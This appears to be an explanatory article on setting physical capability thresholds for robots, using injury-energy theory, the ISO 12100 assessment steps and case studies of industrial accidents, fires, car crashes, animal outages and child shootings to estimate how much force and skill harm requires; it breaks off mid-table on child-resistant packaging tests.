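# Physical capability thresholds for harm caused by robotic systems

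## What a physical capability threshold is

A physical capability threshold is a stated level of what a machine can physically do, at which stricter safeguards or a ban on a particular use begin to apply. Physical capability includes the machine's mass, speed, force and reach, how far it can travel, and how skilfully it moves. Engineers and regulators need such thresholds for industrial arms, wheeled warehouse robots, legged robots and, more recently, robots that take an instruction in ordinary language and work out their own movements. Anyone assessing one of these machines has to determine at what point it can seriously hurt someone or destroy something.

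A robot's weight and speed only partly determine the harm it can cause. A heavy arm swinging fast can break a skull, but even an arm too light and slow to do that may be strong enough to open a gas tap or drag a pan of hot oil off a stove. Assessors need a common measure to compare such different dangers, and injury researchers settled on energy in the 1960s.

### Energy and injury

The Cornell psychologist James J. Gibson argued in 1961 that only an exchange of energy can injure a living body, so the best way to classify sources of injury is by the form of energy involved (mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical, or electrical). The physician William Haddon reached nearly the same view three months later without having read Gibson. His 1970 paper *On the Escape of Tigers* argued that people and objects are damaged when energy reaches them in larger amounts, or faster, than they can withstand.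 He developed the idea in a 1973 paper that Runyan and Baker called a classic more than 35 years later in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*.

The speed of the energy transfer matters as much as the amount. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon noted that launch puts a huge amount of mechanical energy into an astronaut's body and the return takes it out again, yet a fit adult is unharmed because the transfer is slow enough to keep the forces low. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* describes how Stapp, a researcher who tested deceleration on himself, went from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, in proper restraints, without permanent injury. That is an average deceleration of about 21 times the acceleration of gravity.

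A robot part of mass *m* moving at speed *v* carries kinetic energy of ½*mv*², and stopping it over a distance *d* takes an average force of *mv*²/2*d*. A 10-kilogram part moving at 1 metre per second carries 5 joules. If it stops within 1 centimetre, it exerts 500 newtons on average, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. If padding or a yielding joint lengthens the stop to 5 centimetres, the average drops to 100 newtons. Doubling the speed quadruples both the energy and the force. These figures assume that the struck limb stays put. A limb that can move away is hurt less, and a clamped one can be hurt more, because the motors may keep pushing after the robot has stopped moving.

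People decide where to set a capability threshold for machines, whereas an injury threshold is how much a person's body can bear. Injury thresholds vary considerably, and Haddon named haemophilia and osteoporosis among the conditions that lower them. Robot standards set numerical contact limits for each body part to try to stay below these thresholds.

Haddon also distinguished the energy from whatever carries it to the victim, which he called its vehicle. A hot rivet is a vehicle of heat, a power line is a vehicle of electricity, and a moving object, such as a robot arm that strikes someone, is a vehicle of mechanical energy. But a robot can also do harm by releasing energy that was already in the room. The 10-kilogram arm has 5 joules of kinetic energy. A litre of water just off the boil gives up about 270,000 joules as it cools to skin temperature, and lifting the kettle takes a force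 of about 20 newtons. The ratio of these energies does not measure danger, because a joule of heat and a joule of motion do not injure equally, and much of the heat in a spill goes into the floor. Still, an assessor who measured only the arm's energy would leave out nearly all the energy within its reach. The triggering act is the last physical action before harmful energy or material is released, such as tipping the kettle, and it may need very little strength.

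Haddon's ten general strategies against damage include reducing the amount of a hazard and, separately, preventing the release of a hazard that already exists. Limits on a robot's mass and speed fall under the first strategy, as does lowering vehicle speeds. Limits on what a robot may operate fall under the second, as does timbering a mine roof.

The model must also cover interference with the body's own energy exchange, which is how water and carbon monoxide kill. Haddon counted both as agents of injury alongside the forms of energy. For robots, this includes acts such as blocking a flue, which take hardly any force.

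### Power, reach and skill

Power means mass, speed and force, and it determines how much energy the robot itself can deliver. Reach and mobility determine where the robot can cause harm. An arm bolted to the floor endangers a space that a fence can enclose, while a robot that rolls or climbs stairs can endanger people elsewhere and encounter hazards that nobody put in its workspace. Skill means physical control: precision, grip, timing and the ability to carry out several steps in order. It determines which of the energy sources around the robot it can set off.

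An assessor can measure a robot's power with a scale and a force gauge, and its arm's reach from a drawing, but can assess its skill only through trials on particular tasks. Skill can also substitute for power. A weak but dexterous robot can open a locked cupboard with the key, while a strong, clumsy one would have to break the door. Haddon's barriers include childproof closures on poison containers, and a robot that learns to open one has bypassed a safeguard without becoming stronger. Whether more skill makes a robot more dangerous overall is debatable, because a skilled robot also drops fewer objects.

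A robot's judgement about what to do is separate from its physical capability to do it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, distinguishes recognising an object, choosing an action that the body can perform and learning from the result. In its main example, a robot is told to wash a cup, but its gripper closes without securing it. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable, or the movement may come too late. The robot can fail in any of these ways even if it has correctly decided what to do with the cup. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Even if the hand moves correctly, the glass can still break because the robot failed to reason that it would not stay in place.

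Assessors have good reason to measure a robot's body separately from the intelligence that directs it, because a software update can change how the robot chooses its actions overnight, while its mass and motors stay the same. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), a white paper from a new advocacy group called the Physical AI Safety Institute, discusses the idea that robots are only as dangerous as the intelligence that directs them. This is partly right, since a strong robot arm that always chose the right action and carried it out well would hurt nobody.

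### Risk in a kitchen

Suppose a one-armed robot helps in a home kitchen while someone cooks next to a pan of hot oil on the stove. The oil, the flame and the moving arm are hazards, meaning sources of possible harm. Exposure is how often and how long the cook is within reach of a hazard, say forty minutes a day. Dividing the number of accidents by the total hours of exposure gives the accident rate, so two burns in 1,000 hours of cooking is a rate a hundred times higher than two burns in 100,000 hours.

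Severity is how bad the harm would be. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the new edition of the machinery standard ISO 12100, grades it from slight through serious to death, and requires assessors to consider the worst harm that can realistically occur, even if it is unlikely. Risk combines severity with the probability of harm, which depends on the cook's exposure, how often something goes wrong (such as the arm catching the pan handle), and the cook's chances of getting out of the way. Moving the cook to the far side of the room lowers the risk but doesn't change the hazard, while switching to a dish that needs no cooking removes the hazard.

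A safe state is a condition in which the machine can do no harm, and for most machines that means standing still without power. But if a kitchen robot loses power while holding a pan of oil, its gripper may open or its arm may sag. The EU's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex) requires that no moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, fall or fly off when the power fails. A designer can meet that requirement with brakes and a gripper that stays shut without current. But a motionless robot holding oil over a lit burner is still not safe for long, so the designer has to work out a safe state for each task.

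The ISO draft covers only injury and damage to health, but according to a note in the draft, the same process works equally well for property damage. An assessor will want to assess both for a machine that could start a fire.

### Programmed arms and robot foundation models

A programmed industrial arm repeats movements that an engineer has specified. Perlo and colleagues observe that many such machines lack the autonomy and reasoning of AI agents. This makes them easier to assess, because an assessor can inspect the path, the tool and the workpiece beforehand. Researchers later trained robots to generate their own movements, but with a separate program for each task, such as stitching wounds or climbing stairs.

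A robot foundation model is a large learned model that turns instructions and camera images into robot movements, and the instruction can be as loose as "tidy the kitchen". The Physical AI Safety Institute describes one popular way to build one. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, and reassign the least-used entries in its vocabulary as movement commands. Then they record people steering a robot through many tasks by remote control, and train the model until its commands reproduce the recorded movements. The result is a vision-language-action model, which keeps some of the general knowledge of the original model. Other designs add a separate component for movement. Gao and colleagues describe the loop in which the robot operates. Sensors observe, the model selects an action, a controller turns it into motor commands, and the model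 uses new observations to make the next decision.

These models fail often. The Institute puts published success rates at around 80 to 90% on controlled benchmarks and estimates that, in service today, the robots would fail at least one task in five. Failures include a robot freezing as well as breaking a glass or hitting someone, so this is not an accident rate. The larger change for an assessor is that nobody can any longer list in advance everything a robot will do, because its instructions are open-ended, though the assessor can still establish what its body cannot do.

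### Duties and limits

Once a machine passes a physical capability threshold, someone has a duty to fit a guard, commission a test, keep people away or abandon that use of the machine. Annex I of the EU's Machinery Regulation works similarly. According to a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, it lists categories of machinery to which set assessment procedures apply. Those procedures are triggered by the kind of machine, whereas a capability threshold would use a measured property, such as energy in joules or force in newtons, or a demonstrated ability, such as opening a childproof cap.

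A limit in either hardware or software can keep a machine below a threshold. A motor too weak to press harder than 100 newtons is an inherent limit, which holds even if all the software fails. A program can also hold a more powerful motor to 100 newtons, but it gives no protection when the program has a fault, a sensor misreads or someone changes the setting. The ISO draft warns, for example, that a remote update could switch the expected state of an interlock (the device that blocks hazardous functions while a guard is open) from locked to unlocked.

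ISO puts design measures first, such as low actuating forces and limits on the mass or speed of moving parts, because they are likely to remain effective, whereas experience shows that good safeguards can fail and that people bypass them. Haddon reported a similar pattern in public health, where measures that require no action from the individual work far better than those that need continual cooperation.

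Inherent limits restrict the work a robot can do, since an arm too weak to bruise anyone is also too weak to lift a full stockpot. The limits must also account for what the robot is holding, because a 3-kilogram pan adds to the moving mass and a knife concentrates a modest force on a thin edge. A force cap of 100 newtons also doesn't prevent scalding from a kettle, which takes only 20 newtons to move.

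### The steps of an assessment under ISO 12100

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still in force, but the catalogue entry for ISO's *Safety of machinery* shows that the 2025 draft will replace it. The text is still being revised, and a newer draft, issued in Germany as DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for public comment until 14 September 2026. The 2025 draft gives the procedure in five steps.

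1. Determine the limits of the machine: its intended use, the misuse one can readily foresee, the space it needs and its working life.
2. Identify the hazards, and the situations that expose people to them, from installation to scrapping.
3. Estimate the risk of each from severity and probability.
4. Evaluate the risk and decide whether it needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk, and go round again until the risk is tolerable.

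In the last step, designers first change the machine itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then turn to warnings and instructions, which ISO does not accept as a substitute for either. After each measure, they check whether it has created a new hazard.

For robots that learn, the draft expands the first step to include limits on the use of AI, such as the type of training data. It also counts unintended self-evolving behaviour of AI among the causes of malfunction. The assessment excludes illegal misuse and human behaviour that is not readily predictable, but it covers cyber threats that could affect safety.

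The ISO draft says that risk can only be estimated qualitatively in many applications, and it advises putting effort into reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision. It says assessors should collect the accident history of the machine or similar ones, but should not presume that the risk is low because the record is short or empty. Robots that have barely entered people's homes are bound to have short records.

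## What accidents caused by people show about skill

Robots have a short accident record, but people have caused accidents for generations while opening valves, driving vehicles and cooking on stoves, and investigators have described these accidents in detail. An assessor can use their accounts to estimate how much physical capability a harmful act takes. If a worker released several tonnes of flammable gas with a switch and a hose, the release took only ordinary manual ability, and a robot of similar strength and skill in the same place could cause it too.

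The part of an accident report to look for is the triggering act. Five questions bring out what that act required:

- How much force did it take?
- How much precision did it take?
- How many steps did the person have to complete, and in what order?
- How little time did the person have?
- Whose energy did the damage?

The first question concerns the robot's power, and the next three concern its skill. A robot may be skilled in some ways but not others. For example, one that slots a plug into a socket every time may still lose its place in a six-step task. The question about energy helps decide whether limiting the robot's own mass and speed could have prevented the damage, or whether only limiting what it may operate would have worked.

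Accidents are better evidence than sabotage of the skill needed to cause harm. A saboteur may have unusual strength or training, but an accident requires only what someone did during ordinary work, without trying to cause damage.

### A valve on the wrong reactor: Illiopolis, 2004

The Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under pressure in reactors. On the night of 23 April 2004, an explosion there killed five workers and severely injured three. The operator at the valve was among the dead, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) gives only the most likely sequence of events, which investigators reconstructed from physical evidence and interviews with survivors.

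The operator had been washing out an empty reactor, D306, and his next job was to drain it from the floor below. He probably walked to D310 instead, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors and was in the middle of a batch. The reactors and control panels were numbered, and lamps showed whether each valve was open. When he tried to open the bottom valve, an interlock kept it shut, as it did whenever the reactor pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch. Plant staff later estimated the pressure at about 70. He apparently thought the valve was faulty and the reactor was full of dirty water, so he used an emergency air hose to bypass the interlock and open the valve.

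About 6,800 kilograms of vinyl chloride escaped. The operators upstairs did not know about the bypass. They tried to vent the reactor to slow the leak and were still at the controls when the vapour ignited, two and a half to five minutes after the release began.

Borden Chemical, the previous owner, had added the hose so that operators could open the valve and connect an overheating reactor to an empty one. They would need to do this at the same pressures at which the interlock blocked the valve. The rules required a supervisor to authorise the hose's use but not to watch. Anyone could get at the hose, and operators could use it without leaving any sign that they had. A 1992 hazard review recommended a bypass that needed a supervisor's key, but neither owner installed one.

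The operator needed little strength because compressed air moved the valve. He needed enough dexterity to attach a hose with a quick-connect fitting, and he had to know what the hose was for. To ask about the reactor's status, he would have had to climb the stairs from the lower floor.

Other operators have made much the same mistake. At Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge in June 2003, an operator went to the wrong reactor, unbolted a cover and opened a motor-driven drain valve, although both reactors had labels and he could have heard the stirrer running in the full one. About 3,600 kilograms of vinyl chloride escaped and dispersed without catching fire. Managers at Illiopolis learned of this and did nothing, because Baton Rouge had no interlock and they thought the two operations too different to compare. In February 2004 an operator at Illiopolis used the emergency hose without permission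 and emptied a running reactor into another tank. The company missed its 1 April deadline for a safer bypass, and the explosion came 22 days later. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also lists older cases of operators emptying the wrong reactor, including one in Japan in 1961 that killed four people and one in New Jersey in 1966 that killed one and destroyed the plant.

Nearly the same act therefore led to outcomes ranging from a gas cloud that blew away to five deaths. The outcome depended mostly on whether the gas ignited, so an assessor should not judge how difficult an act was by how severe its outcome was.

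The Baton Rouge case also shows a weakness in relying on difficulty as a safeguard. Unbolting a cover takes longer than turning a switch, and a clumsy person or robot might have given up. The operator had the skill and believed he was doing the right job, so the extra work did not stop him. Skill lets a person or machine get further in acting on a mistaken belief before a physical obstacle stops them.

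### A towed trailer: Point Comfort, 2005

On 6 October 2005, eighteen months after Illiopolis, a forklift driver at Formosa's complex in Point Comfort, Texas, started a fire that burned for five days. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fire at Formosa Plastics Corporation* (2006), he was towing a trailer under a pipe rack and backed into a gap between two columns to turn round. When he drove forward, the trailer caught on a small drain valve that stuck out from a strainer in a propylene line. It pulled out the valve and its pipe, leaving a hole 1.9 inches (4.8 centimetres) across.

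Liquid propylene at 216 pounds per square inch sprayed out and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited about two minutes later. Sixteen workers were hurt, one seriously. Operators had tried to reach the hand valves that could have stopped the flow, but the cloud drove them back. About half an hour into the fire, steel columns without fireproofing gave way and crimped the emergency vent pipes, causing more ruptures that fed the fire.

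The five questions give these answers for the two accidents:

| Question | Illiopolis | Point Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Enough to attach a hose and turn a switch | Enough to tear a threaded pipe out of its fitting |
| Precision | Attaching a hose to the right fitting | None, since the driver was not aiming at the valve |
| Steps | Several, in order | One: driving forward |
| Time | No deadline | No deadline |
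| Energy | Pressurised vinyl chloride, which then burned | The forklift's to break the pipe, then burning propylene |

At Point Comfort the force came from the vehicle. If the forklift, trailer and load weighed four tonnes and moved at 1 metre per second, they had 2,000 joules of kinetic energy, 400 times as much as a 10-kilogram robot part at that speed. The engine could also keep pulling after the trailer snagged. The propylene was already pushing outwards with about 2,700 newtons, the weight of about 280 kilograms, on an area the size of the hole, so once the threads gave way, the pressure drove the release without further force from the vehicle.

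Assessors need to check both strength and skill. A threshold based on strength alone would have flagged the forklift but missed the man with the hose, and one based on skill alone would have done the opposite, because pulling out the valve with the forklift took only ordinary driving. A robot may also exceed one threshold while staying well below the other. A heavy warehouse robot with no arms resembles the forklift, while a light two-armed robot that can handle hoses resembles the man.

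Before the unit started up, a Formosa team had considered what would happen if a truck hit process piping. The team judged that the consequences would be severe but expected such a collision less than once in 20 years, so it rated the overall risk low and accepted the existing rules as sufficient. Those rules included a speed limit and vehicle permits but did not specify where in the unit vehicles could go. Design drawings showed access ways, but nobody had marked them on the ground. The plant had physical barriers around its firefighting equipment but none around the propylene valve.

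A mobile robot with a good map might have kept to the access ways on the drawings, but one that steered by its cameras would have found an open space large enough to turn in, as the driver did. A post in front of the valve would have protected it regardless of who or what was driving.

### Cooking fires and the act of walking away

Nearly everyone has access to a stove, unlike a reactor. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Cooking Fire Trends (2014-2023)* reports 167,800 cooking fires in 2023, with 125 deaths and 2,500 injuries. The agency's *Residential Fire Estimate Summaries (2014-2023)* reports 344,600 residential building fires from all causes that year, with 2,890 deaths. Cooking started nearly half of the fires and accounted for about 4% of the deaths.

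*December is a leading month for U.S. home fires* (2025), from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a body that writes fire standards, gives more recent figures. It attributes 48% of home structure fires, 35% of injuries and 16% of deaths to kitchen and cooking equipment, based on annual averages for 2020 to 2024. The two sources agree on the share of fires but differ by a factor of almost four on the share of deaths. The choice of years probably can't explain so wide a gap, so an assessor who wants deaths per thousand fires should take the counts of deaths and fires from the same source. The Fire Administration's figures give less than one death and about 15 injuries per thousand cooking fires.

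In the NFPA averages, unattended equipment played a part in a quarter of cooking fires and in 43% of the deaths from them. Turning a knob to light a burner takes very little force, precision or time, and the stove supplies the energy. The danger then grows the longer the cook leaves the stove unattended, which reverses the question about time.

A robot that lights a burner and then freezes has left a stove unattended, but engineers running a trial would record only a failed task. A burner that turns itself off would prevent this hazard, whether a robot or a person left it on. Reducing the robot's strength would not prevent it.

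According to an older NFPA report on home cooking fires, more than half of the non-fatal injuries happened when people tried to control the fire themselves. Responding to a fire can take far more skill than starting one. Lifting a burning pan without spilling it takes a steady hand and some speed, and a mistake can spread the fire. If a developer wants a home robot to deal with fires, the assessor should treat each response as another possible triggering act and ask the five questions about it.

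### What the 94% figure for car crashes means

A driver controls far more energy than a cook does. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, and the driver directs it with light movements of the hands and feet. Drivers also act under time pressure, which was largely absent when the operator opened the valve or the cook left the stove.

The most detailed US evidence on how crashes begin comes from a survey that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described in a report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). From July 2005 to December 2007, researchers in selected areas listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene. They sampled by place, time of day and day of the week, and included crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight if an ambulance had been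 sent and at least one light passenger vehicle needed towing. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, examined the vehicles and the road, and collected data on at least 600 items. The final sample of 5,471 crashes was weighted to represent about 2.19 million nationwide.

The researchers treated each crash as a chain of events. They identified the critical event that made the collision unavoidable and the "critical reason" for that event, which is often the last failure in the chain. They normally assigned one critical reason per crash and listed other factors, such as rain or fatigue, without judging whether these had contributed.

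NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) gives the result that became famous. Researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with 2% unknown. The driver's share has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Among the crashes assigned to drivers, the errors divide as follows:

| Type of driver error | Examples | Share |
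|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Inattention, distraction, failing to look properly | 41% |
| Decision | Driving too fast for conditions, misjudging a gap | 33% |
| Performance | Overcorrecting, poor control of direction | 11% |
| Non-performance | Mostly falling asleep | 7% |
| Other | | 8% |

The 2008 report, which used an earlier version of the data, has 34% for decision errors and 10% for performance errors.

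Only performance errors, which account for roughly one crash in ten, are failures of physical skill. Recognition and decision errors together account for about 70% of crashes in the survey, and in most of those the driver could presumably steer and brake well. The coding involves judgement, and a driver who brakes late because he looked up late is counted under recognition errors even if he also braked poorly. Even so, the survey suggests that better vehicle control would prevent only a small share of crashes. This is a reason to test whether a robot can detect a person in its path separately from whether it can stop in time.

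The 94% figure does not mean that drivers alone cause 94% of crashes, because NHTSA defines a critical reason as the immediate reason for the critical event. Both reports caution against treating it as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. In one NHTSA example, a pickup driver accelerated to overtake a minivan on a wet, curving highway. The truck spun, hit a concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan. The truck's rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre. NHTSA uses the case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, yet it recorded the critical reason as a driver's decision error, driving too fast for heavy rain. With better tyres, she might have kept control at the same speed. The tyres, the rain and the speed may all have been necessary for the crash, but the method allows only one critical reason.

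In another case, a driver went through a stop sign that overgrown branches had completely covered, and hit a car crossing the junction. Researchers assigned the critical reason to the road. But the driver was also thinking about an appointment and did not know the route well, so another researcher could easily have blamed inattention.

The survey was also better at finding drivers' errors than mechanical faults. Researchers inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily see worn tyres but might have missed a faulty steering part. NHTSA cautions that the results may not represent the role of internal defects.

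Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Solution* (2020) criticises organisations that still cite human error as the cause of crashes despite these warnings. A machine driver on the same road would still have to cope with the worn tyres and the hidden sign, and it would make its own errors of recognition and decision. Someone who believes that drivers cause 94% of crashes might therefore wrongly expect a machine to prevent nearly all of them.

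### Shares of accidents and rates of error

Estimates like the 94% figure also exist for chemical plants, and an appendix to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Illiopolis report collects several. Joschek (1981) attributed 80 to 90% of all accidents in the chemical process industry to human error. Butikofer (1986) attributed 41% of accidents in petrochemical and refinery units to personnel and maintenance failures, the same share as equipment and design failures. Uehara and Hasegawa (1986) attributed 58% of refinery fires to human error, but they included improper design, materials and inspection. Misoperation, the category closest to opening the wrong valve, made up only 11% in their breakdown. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from whose errors each author counted, such as whether a badly designed valve counts as the designer's error.

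An assessor could not use even a perfectly consistent share to work out how likely a person is to get a particular task wrong. That requires an error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of attempts. If operators empty reactors 5,000 times and go to the wrong reactor twice, their error rate is 1 in 2,500. An investigator who arrives after an explosion sees the two errors but has no reason to count the thousands of times operators went to the right reactor.

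The crash survey has the same limitation. About 18% of the drivers in it were doing something else inside the vehicle, most often talking to a passenger or on the phone. This figure can't show whether conversation makes a crash more likely without data on how many drivers were talking and did not crash.

Error rates matter even more once a machine takes over a task, because it may perform the task far more often. A robot that goes to the wrong valve once in 2,500 attempts is as reliable as those imaginary operators, but if it makes ten times as many attempts in a year, it will make ten times as many errors. Robots running the same software can also share a fault, so a hundred of them may misread the same label. People differ in their habits and may catch one another's mistakes.

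Human error rates would not carry over directly to robots. Fatigued drivers in the survey were twice as likely as others to make performance errors, and a robot does not get tired. But people also do many difficult things without noticing the difficulty, such as finding a loose hose in poor light and turning it to fit. Accident reports mention these actions briefly, if at all, so an assessor who counts only the reported steps may conclude that a task is simple when a robot would fail at it. The reports are good evidence that a certain amount of skill was enough for a human, but a robot has to be tested on the same movements before anyone assumes it has that skill.

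### Access as a hidden requirement

In an accident report, the person is already at the valve, the wheel or the stove when the triggering act begins. The operator at Illiopolis worked at the plant, was familiar with the reactors and knew about the emergency hose. The forklift driver had a vehicle and worked on a site that issued vehicle permits. A driver has the keys to a car, and a cook usually lives in the house. The answers to the five questions leave out this access and knowledge, but none of these people could have caused the accident without it.

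Formosa's attempts to restrict access to reactor valves after the earlier accidents show how important that access is. At Baton Rouge, the company locked all reactor drain valves when they were not in use and gave the keys only to supervisors. At Delaware City, it secured each bottom valve with a chain and two locks. The cleaning operator held one key, and a colleague in the control room held the other. In May 2005 the colleague handed over the second key, as the policy provided, but stayed in the control room because someone always had to be there. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and released about 1,100 kilograms of vinyl chloride.

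The operator got past two locks by asking a colleague who trusted him. Picking them would have taken considerable skill. People can give a robot access in the same way. A householder who opens the cupboard for it, or a plant manager who gives it a pass for every door, removes an obstacle that the robot might never have overcome with its own hands. The capability threshold for operating the valve is then much lower than it would be if the robot had to get past the lock itself.

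The assessor should therefore record, alongside the five answers, how the person reached the hazard and which obstacles along the way the robot would still face. If the robot is an arm bolted to a bench in another room, it can't reach the valve, so locking the valve may make no difference. If it is a mobile robot that staff routinely let through doors, the lock helps only if somebody checks which valve the robot is about to open before unlocking it. At Delaware City, that would have meant sending a second person to the reactor with the second key.

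Access can also make up for a lack of skill. A toddler or a dog that lives in the house is more likely to light the stove than a skilled adult who cannot enter the kitchen, because it can reach the controls every day, even though its movements are far less precise.

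## Accidents caused by young children and animals

The accidents at Illiopolis and Point Comfort required the ordinary skill of a working adult. An assessor has to look at accidents caused by toddlers, pets and wild animals to find out how little skill is enough to cause serious harm. If a three-year-old has fired a pistol, then a three-year-old's strength and dexterity are enough to fire it.

These cases show what harm is possible at a given level of skill, but not how often a robot would cause it, because a toddler pulls at things out of curiosity while a robot's movements depend on its task.

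### Animals on power lines

In June 2026 a snake touched equipment at a substation in Statesville, North Carolina, and 4,500 customers lost power, according to WSOC-TV's *Power restored after snake causes outage for over 4,000 customers in Statesville* (2026). An animal typically causes such an outage by bridging two parts at different voltages, so current flows through its body. This takes no grip or precision and hardly any force, and the grid supplies all the energy.

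The American Public Power Association collects outage records from more than 320 publicly owned utilities in the US. In 2023 these utilities logged 73,694 sustained outages (those lasting more than a few minutes). They attributed 7,196 to squirrels, 2,506 to birds and 4,193 to other wildlife, or 19% in total. The true share may be higher, because the utilities could not identify a cause for another 6,992. The figures exclude privately owned utilities, so they are not national totals.

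Most of these outages do little damage. In Nebraska Public Media's *Squirrels are the leading cause of power outages in the Midwest*, the utility in Grand Island attributes 28% of its 263 outages in one year to squirrels, but only about 11% of the total outage time. Small outages there affect up to 20 customers. The snake cut off more than 200 times as many customers because it was in a substation.

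A squirrel climbs better than almost any robot, but it needs that agility only to reach the wires. A robot that staff let into a substation to read gauges could cause an accident without being as agile.

Utilities protect their lines mainly with distance and insulation. An engineering director at a utility in Oregon told Public Power Magazine's *Reliable Advantage* (2024) that longer crossarms, which hold the wires farther apart, had reduced trouble with ospreys and other large birds. Macon, Missouri, fitted squirrel guards, and its outages fell from about 70 a year to between 30 and 40 over ten years. Macon had no unguarded lines for comparison, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. Wider spacing works against even a clever animal if it cannot reach across the gap, but a robot carrying a metal pole might bridge a gap that an osprey cannot.

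### Fires started by pets and by children at play

Pets and wild animals cause about 750 home fires a year in the US, according to an NFPA estimate in the Washington State Patrol's *Pet Fire Safety* (2025). That is about 0.2% of the residential building fires that the U.S. Fire Administration counted in 2023. Other notices and news articles give figures from 700 (a Newberry County leaflet) to 1,000 (Connection Newspapers' *Protecting Your Pets from (Starting) Fires at Home*).

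All these numbers are rough. According to *Home Structure Fires*, the NFPA combines a survey of fire departments with more detailed reports on individual fires, so it can count an animal's involvement only if someone recorded it. A fire captain told Connection Newspapers that investigators often can't be sure whether a pet started a fire. The estimate also covers squirrels and chipmunks that chew through wires, according to The Columbian. A safety sheet from the City of Kinston describes animals as having a part in starting these fires, which is a weaker claim than causing them.

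Cooking equipment, fireplaces, chimneys, lighting and candles account for roughly three-quarters of the fires in Newberry County's leaflet. In most of these fires, a person had probably already lit the flame or switched on the heat, and the animal only had to knock something over. A robot could start a fire with no more skill than this by brushing against a candle with its elbow.

Children who play with fire do much more harm. Fire-play caused an average of 49,300 fires, 80 deaths and 860 injuries a year from 2007 to 2011, according to NFPA's *Playing With Fire Fact Sheet* (2014). Three-quarters of the fires were outdoors or in rubbish, but most deaths happen indoors. Home structure fires accounted for 7,900 of 57,700 fires and 104 of 113 deaths a year from 2004 to 2008, according to NFPA's *Children Playing with Fire Fact Sheet* (2010).

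This comes to about 13 deaths per thousand home fires, compared with less than one per thousand cooking fires. The figures cover different years, but that explains little of such a wide gap. NFPA's *Children Playing with Fire Fact Sheet* (2009) suggests a reason. Children start most of these home fires with lighters or matches, 42% of the fires begin in a bedroom, and they mainly burn mattresses, bedding or clothing. A cook usually has the flame on a stove, with less around it that can catch fire. The severity of a fire therefore depends heavily on where the flame is. These counts are more than a decade old, so an assessor should not use them to estimate the current number of such fires.

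### Shootings by young children

In *Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years*, Wilson, Mintz and colleagues studied 1,262 unintentional gun deaths of people under 18 in the US between 2003 and 2021. They used a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention database that links death certificates with police, coroner and medical examiner reports, and read the written accounts to check the coding. The total is an undercount and does not give a national rate, because only seven states supplied data for the whole period and the study excludes Florida.

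Children aged 5 or under fired the gun in at least 260 of these deaths, about a fifth. In 212 cases the child shot himself or herself, and in the other 48 a child aged 2 to 5 shot someone else. The real number may be higher, because in many other cases investigators did not know who fired or how old the shooter was. The Arkansas Department of Education's *Firearm Safety Incident Data and Risk Factors* cites hospital guidance that children as young as 3 may be strong enough to pull a handgun's trigger.

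The records also give some idea of how far extra steps protect the youngest children. This comparison leaves out guns that were already in use, for example on a hunt, and cases in which nobody knew how the owner had stored the gun:

| Age of victim | Owner had locked the gun away | Owner had stored the gun unloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3 of 255 deaths (1%) | 0 of 199 deaths (0%) |
| 6–17 | 31 of 287 deaths (11%) | 28 of 257 deaths (11%) |

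Most small children seem unable to find a key or load a gun, while some older ones can. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it gives the ages of the victims rather than the shooters, and families with toddlers may store guns differently from families with teenagers. Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey in which about 15% of children in homes with guns lived with one that was both loaded and unlocked. By comparison, among deaths where investigators knew how the gun was stored, 76% involved an unlocked gun and 74% a loaded one. Even allowing for the different years and methods, easy access appears to raise the danger considerably.

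For 28% of the victims aged 5 or under whose circumstances were known, someone had mistaken the gun for a toy. A robot tidying toys off a bedroom floor could make the same mistake and might fire the gun just by gripping it. An assessor who considered only whether the robot could aim a gun would miss this risk.

### The test for child-resistant packaging

Some barriers, such as a locked gun cabinet, stop a burglar as well as a toddler, at least for a while. Others are much weaker and work only because the person they are meant to stop lacks skill. Most adults can easily open a cap that has to be pushed down and turned at the same time, but many four-year-olds can't work out how. US law requires child-resistant packaging for various medicines and household chemicals, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) decides whether a package qualifies by having children try to open it.

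CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015; 16 CFR 1700.20) describes a test in which a tester hands identical packages to two children at a time and asks the children to try to open them. The children are healthy, between 42 and 51 months old, and in a familiar place, such as their nursery school.

1. For the first five minutes the children may stand up, bang or pry at the package, talk to each other and watch each other.
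2. The tester then opens a separate package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how.
3. The children try for another five minutes. If either has not yet used their teeth, the tester tells them that they can.

At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes, CPSC specifies. The procedure starts with 50 children and adds groups of 50 only while the result is unclear. The limits on the total number of children who open the package are:

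| Children tested | Pass, first 5 minutes | Fail, first 5 minutes | Pass, full 10 minutes | Fail, full 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
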